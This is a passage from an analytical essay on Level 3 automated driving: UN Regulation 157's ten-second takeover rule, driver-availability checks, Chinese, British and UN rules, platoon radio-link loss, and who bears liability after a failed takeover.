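The car must therefore normally give the driver at least ten seconds to take over. At 130 km/h, a car that keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 525 metres to stop, so it must announce an exit at least that far ahead.

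The driver can take over at any point in the sequence. Holding the wheel is enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking for glances at the road or the mirrors. This resembles Pipkorn's suggestion that the automation stay on until the driver has looked ahead, although a driver who steers or brakes firmly enough can still take over without looking. Once the automation is off, the car must not switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, which removes one source of mode confusion.

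#### Checking that the driver is available

Regulation 157 also requires the car to monitor the driver. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs of availability, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If the signs are missing, the car warns the driver, and it must issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

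If a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, the car may take 30 seconds to notice, warn for 15 seconds and wait another 10 after the request. At 130 km/h, it could travel 2 kilometres before it starts to slow down. Manufacturers can choose shorter intervals, and the car drives itself throughout, so the delay matters only if the car meets a problem it can't handle.

A driver who is awake but absorbed in an email could also pass this check.

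#### When the ten seconds do not apply

After a severe failure, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. The regulation's examples include the loss of an essential control unit, the power supply or the brakes, and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A single failed sensor is not normally considered severe. A severe failure may also leave the system unable to meet the regulation's requirements, in which case it need only "aim at enabling a safe transition of control" to the driver.

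This concession is realistic, since a car with failed brakes cannot stop normally, whatever the rules require. But it leaves the driver's time to take over least certain in the kind of emergency that the Ethics Commission wanted the car to handle alone.

### Ten seconds in law and in experiments

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected. But it is shorter than the 15 seconds that drivers in Gothenburg needed to watch the road normally again, or the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers in Merat's study needed to steer steadily. The regulation gives most people enough time to take the wheel, but it also lets them take control before they understand the traffic. A driver who grabs the wheel and looks ahead after two seconds gets control at that point.

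The car may reach a hazard before the ten-second wait is over. Regulation 157 requires a car approved for 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. If a stationary lorry comes into view at that distance, a car travelling at 130 km/h will reach it in 4.2 seconds. The car must therefore be able to stop by itself. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, so it has to start braking within about half a second.

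Gold's volunteers had five or seven seconds to avoid a crash ahead, a task the regulation assigns to the car. The legal arrangement is therefore safer than the most alarming simulator results suggest. Drivers mainly have to respond to takeover requests for exits, weather, missing lane markings and failed parts, and in most of those cases a crash is not imminent.

The protection applies only "upon detection", so the driver gets no request to take over if a failure goes undetected. A driver can also make things worse by intervening while the car is already braking for the lorry. The regulation allows for this by letting the car delay giving up control until the danger of a collision has passed and suppress an input that would cause one.

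### Newer rules in China, Britain and the United Nations

China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026). It replaces a recommended standard from 2024. The new standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers will have to test their systems in simulation, on test tracks and on roads.

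The standard requires Level 3 cars to monitor the driver's ability to take over. How much this achieves will depend on whether cars must look for more than the blinking and head movements that the UN rules accept.

The UN has also moved beyond lane keeping. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems in general. One is a regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists as number 185. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries outside the UN's type-approval system can also adopt. Both rely on a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell, used instead of a single performance figure that every car must reach.

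For takeovers, this approach could be better or worse than a fixed ten seconds. An assessor could ask a maker to show how the slowest 5% of its customers respond, which a fixed time doesn't measure. But a maker could also use averages to persuade an assessor who didn't know how misleading they are. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation also requires makers to monitor cars after sale and report problems. If those reports include missed takeover requests, they could supply some of the records that researchers now lack. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the two sets of rules the beginning of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

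Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a new legal role, the user-in-charge, for a person who is in a position to drive a car while an authorized automated system drives it. The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, for example if it speeds, but still has to make sure that it is insured and that children wear seat belts. After a takeover request, this immunity lasts until the person takes control or a set period runs out. The Act requires that the period be long enough for the person to prepare and take over, and that the car be able to deal safely with someone who doesn't.

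The Act is not yet fully in force. The government said in 2025 that it planned to implement all of it in the second half of 2027. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, explains how Britain currently lists self-driving vehicles under a 2018 Act.

### Lost radio links and simultaneous requests

The main text of Regulation 157 has no provision for V2V communication, and it largely avoids the problem of a lost radio link by requiring longer gaps. At 60 km/h, a car must stay at least 1.6 seconds (26.7 metres) behind the vehicle ahead, so a platoon with 5-metre gaps would break the rule. At higher speeds, the car must follow the national rules on distance. It must also avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. A car that meets these requirements with its own sensors can lose a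 radio link without danger.

If a system needed data from other cars, the regulation's general wording might cover a lost connection. The regulation counts the "loss of necessary calculation data for the driving path" as a failure, and the system must issue a takeover request immediately if a failure stops it from meeting the requirements.

That would be a poor rule for a platoon, because every car would have to issue its takeover request at once, before the gaps between cars had widened. The regulation approves vehicle types individually, and its main text does not cover several neighbouring cars issuing takeover requests together, or stopping in the same lane because their drivers did not respond.

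The newer rules' requirements are less clear. According to TechNode, a technology news site, the Chinese standard covers driving, human-machine interaction, notices to users, safety assurance and remote assistance. Neither that list nor GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the UN technical regulation mentions lost V2V links or simultaneous requests, though a short summary could easily omit such details. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues that the UN rules make fast, reliable radio links more important. But ERTICO, a partnership that promotes intelligent transport, bases this on the need to monitor cars, update their software and report events, all of which a car can do without a plan for losing its link in a platoon.

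### Who is to blame after a failed takeover

Suppose Clara is answering an email, as the law allows, when her Level 3 car signals her to take over. She takes the wheel after four seconds, moves into the next lane and hits a car in her blind spot. Suppose also that Dan took sleeping pills before setting off. He does not wake when his car signals him to take over, so it stops in its lane and a lorry hits it.

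Dan is easier to blame than Clara, although he did nothing after the request. His mistake came earlier, when he took sleeping pills before driving, which almost anyone can avoid doing. Clara responded quickly but, like most of Gold's volunteers who changed lanes, did not look over her shoulder. If people can be blamed only for failing to do what they could have done, the case for blaming her is much weaker.

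Courts apply a similar idea to negligence by asking what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. But takeover experiments don't provide a simple answer. In the Binghamton study, the comparison group took over successfully 93 per cent of the time. This could mean that the task is manageable and the drivers who failed were careless, or that every driver fails about one request in 14 and those who failed were no more careless than the rest.

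#### Shifting liability to the maker

Rule 10 of the Ethics Commission moves accountability from the motorist to the makers and operators of the technology, and to the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. Under rule 11, makers must also monitor and improve systems they have already sold. The maker chose and tested the time budget and the warning, and can change them for every car through an update, while Clara could do none of this. A maker that pays for failed takeovers also has a reason to find out why they happen.

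If the maker's liability ended the moment a driver touched the wheel, the maker would have an incentive to hand over control just before a crash. Extending liability for a fixed 40 seconds would prevent this but would also protect a driver who took over and then deliberately raced another car. A better test of the maker's liability is whether the crash resulted from something the driver had not yet had a fair chance to notice.

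The main objection is that a failed takeover need not mean that the car was defective. The Commission itself compares automated systems with airbags. When an airbag kills someone, the maker is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to reduce the risk. A maker could argue that it had followed every rule and that Clara was unlucky, which would leave nobody to blame for the injuries in the other car.

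Insurance can compensate the victims without settling that question. Under Britain's 2018 Act, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Clara had already taken over, so her crash would be treated as an ordinary driver's crash unless the law also took account of what happened before she did.

More parties could be liable when a car is networked. The Commission would make car makers responsible for the safety-related data their cars use, including data they buy from others, but suggests that telecommunications operators could be liable for transmitting it reliably. If cars from five makers collided in a platoon, each maker could blame the network, and the operator could argue that the cars should not have depended on it.

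The evidence may not be good enough to decide whether the driver or the car was at fault. Regulation 157 requires a recorder that stores when and why the car issued a takeover request and how the driver switched the automation off. Its timestamps need to be accurate only to within one second, and a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in that time. The required entries don't include where the driver was looking. A separate crash recorder may record speed and braking more precisely, but it will not show what the driver had understood.

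#### What the driver can still owe

Germany's amendments to its Road Traffic Act allowing Level 3 driving took effect on 21 June 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance* (2017). Drivers may turn their attention away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the car signals them to, or if obvious circumstances show that the automation can no longer be used properly. ADAC had supported the bill in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines (x.) Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, calling a binding legal framework indispensable for manufacturers and customers.

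There are good reasons to keep some duty of this kind. Only the driver knows whether they have taken sleeping pills, and a driver with no such duty would have little reason to stay awake. The driver also chooses to switch the system on and benefits from the free time.

But a duty is fair only if people can fulfil it. Most people can stay awake, sober and in the seat, and can respond to a loud request. "Without delay" also allows for human limits, because the German civil code defines the term as without culpable delay, and a few seconds spent looking up are not culpable.

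The duty to notice obvious circumstances is more doubtful. A driver who is reading can be expected to feel a burst tyre, but not to see that the lane markings have disappeared. If a car in a platoon loses its radio link and gives no warning, the driver may have nothing obvious to notice.

### Whether makers should skip Level 3

Taken literally, rule 19 gives carmakers a reason to skip Level 3. If the car must be able to reach safety without help, the driver is needed only to continue the trip. A carmaker could wait until it can build a Level 4 system for certain roads and leave the other roads to the driver. The car would still hand over at the exit, but a driver who had fallen asleep would cause a delay instead of an emergency, and what Clara could have done in four seconds would rarely matter. Mercedes reportedly plans to take this approach, though accounts differ.

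Waiting has risks, because in the meantime many drivers will not go back to driving by hand but will buy hands-free Level 2 systems, which depend on constant human attention. In the Gothenburg track experiment, 28 per cent of the people supervising such a system hit an object they were looking at. A Level 3 car that has to stop for such an object by itself could well be safer, even if some of its drivers respond badly to requests to take over.

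Under the Ethics Commission's rule 2, authorities may license an automated system only if it is expected to do less harm than human driving. A system can meet this standard even if some takeovers cause harm, as long as the automation prevents more harm than they cause. But too few people have driven Level 3 cars for anyone to know whether the cars meet the standard.

Regulators could also allow Level 3 only where the car can nearly always stop safely. Regulation 157 partly does this by allowing a car to exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. But the regulation does not require the road to have a hard shoulder, so in a long tunnel the car may still have to stop in its lane.
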